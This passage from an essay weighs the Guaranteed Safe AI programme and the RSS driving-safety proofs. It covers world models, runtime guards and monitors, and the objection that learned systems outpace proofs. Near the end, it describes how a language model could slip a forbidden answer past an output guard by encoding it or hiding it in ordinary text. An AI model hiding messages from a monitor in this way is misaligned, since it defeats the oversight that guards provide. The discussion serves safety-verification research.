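Dalrymple and colleagues place proofs like this in a general programme, Guaranteed Safe AI. It asks for three components, which RSS supplies to different degrees:

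| Component | What the programme asks for | What RSS supplies |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, cautious wherever it is uncertain | Equations of motion and limits on other road users, but no model of how sensors or tyres fail |
| Safety specification | A precise statement of which effects are acceptable, ideally settled by public deliberation | Safe distances and proper responses, with the numbers left to regulators |
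| Verifier | A checkable proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, for the system in that world model | A proof about the rules, but not about any particular car's software |

RSS is strongest on the specification. It fits level 3 on the programme's scale, which runs from 0 (no specification) to 7 (everything people might want, in every context). Level 3 covers hand-written specifications for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally. The verifier is the weakest part, but a guard that checks each command while the car drives would help, since the programme accepts checks at run time as well as in advance.

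The programme's own self-driving car example needs considerably more than RSS. It has a ranked set of rules, models of the weather and of people's preferences, and monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If those assumptions fail, a backup system takes over, with a smaller specification that relies on weaker assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues include the backup because switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe.

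### The bitter-lesson objection

The bitter lesson, Sutton's claim that general methods using more computation eventually win, suggests that such a programme will be left behind. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* draws a similar conclusion for AI safety, that the fastest route to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work. As an argument against proofs for cars, the objection has four premises:

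1. The best drivers will come from general learning methods, not hand-written rules.
2. People cannot see how such systems reach their decisions.
3. A safety proof needs a world model that people have written by hand.
4. That world model must predict traffic about as well as the learned driver does.

If all four are true, the gap between what cars can do and what anyone can prove about them will keep growing.

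The claim that learning produces the best drivers looks right for planners, and Tesla's rivals now use learned planners too. It is still unknown whether a fully learned system will also be the safest. RSS is compatible with the claim either way, because it applies to any planner.

A guard can check a command without knowing how the system chose it, so opaque decisions are less of a problem than they seem. Guaranteed Safe AI likewise allows the main system to remain uninterpretable. But the guard still needs positions and speeds in a readable form. Waymo's cars produce these for their own checks, but a network that goes straight from camera images to a path may not produce them.

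The premise about hand-written world models is already false for cars. Under RSS, a learned perception system can supply the positions and speeds, and people write only the equations and limits. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes agents that learn a predictive model and build a symbolic version of it that software can verify. It cites work that measured the error of such learned abstractions, but presents the whole design as a vision. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) concludes from a literature survey that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe, because errors in memory or control can still lead to dangerous decisions.

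More computation also helps the people who write proofs. Tegmark (2025) reported in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic program verification had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in one year. When AI wrote verified programs from scratch, it succeeded in 82 per cent of cases in the programming language Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean. Sutton's pattern could therefore favour verification as much as driving, although better proofs will not establish physical facts such as how hard a lorry can brake.

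The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A commenter discussing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* thought it very likely "totally unworkable" to build an interpretable world model by hand that predicts as well as the AI, even with vast amounts of AI labour. Someone replied that the model does not have to predict that well. RSS, for example, allows for any braking by the car in front up to b_max, so it does not need to forecast whether the driver will brake. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for human behaviour in general, with a world model that lists a range of possible behaviours and a verifier that checks them all.

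For following distances, such ranges can be both reliable and narrow enough to be useful. Even a limit that covers the Porsche in Weast's slides gives a gap that a car can drive with, though a long one. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the programme, was more pessimistic, calling it "risible" to claim that the ranges could be both reliable and usefully narrow. Monitoring at run time is still useful with a conditional guarantee, because engineers use it to find out whether the conditions hold. The same critic supported monitoring but thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

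The critic is right about driving near parked cars. A car that allowed for every child who might run out would have to drive very slowly, so RSS guarantees only that the car will not be responsible for a collision. A driver who notices feet under a van can do better than that by predicting that someone may step out. In such places the premise is roughly true, and learning has an advantage that a distance formula cannot match.

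### What other domains may lack

Driving is unusually well suited to proof because stopping distance depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure, and only the next few seconds matter. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. Persuasion is harder still, since nobody has an equivalent of b_max for how far a conversation can change someone's mind. Another critic of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could set a reliable outer limit on human psychology.

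A car can also usually stop. The RSS proof relies on this, because in its model a car can brake at every step and braking ends the danger. Stopping is sometimes dangerous even for a car, as on a railway crossing. A system that runs a power grid cannot make everyone safe by shutting the grid down, and some actions, such as publishing a document, cannot be reversed.

The guard's task is easier in driving because a car's command can be as simple as two numbers, one for steering and one for speed, while a language model's output can contain almost anything. In the discussion of Manheim's post, one commenter noted that a model could write a forbidden answer in a code that the guard can't decode. Manheim replied that the guard could reject anything unintelligible or not clearly safe. That would stop crude codes, but a message can also be hidden in ordinary text, and a stricter guard would reject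 more harmless answers.

Finally, drivers share rules about who must give way, so RSS has a standard of responsibility to formalize. Manheim accepts that this standard is too weak elsewhere. An AI system that explains how to make a biological weapon has not attacked anyone, so it would have to meet a stricter rule, perhaps modelled on the laws against helping a terrorist. He expects that people would first have to work out what counts as safe for an AI system that acts on its own.

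Engineers can sometimes get around these difficulties by proving less. For DNA synthesis, Manheim suggests a guarantee that the company has screened every order for possible misuse. Dalrymple and colleagues want a system that rejects any sequence somebody could use to make a pathogen, which requires a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Manheim's guarantee is much easier to prove, but it would hold even if the screening were poor.
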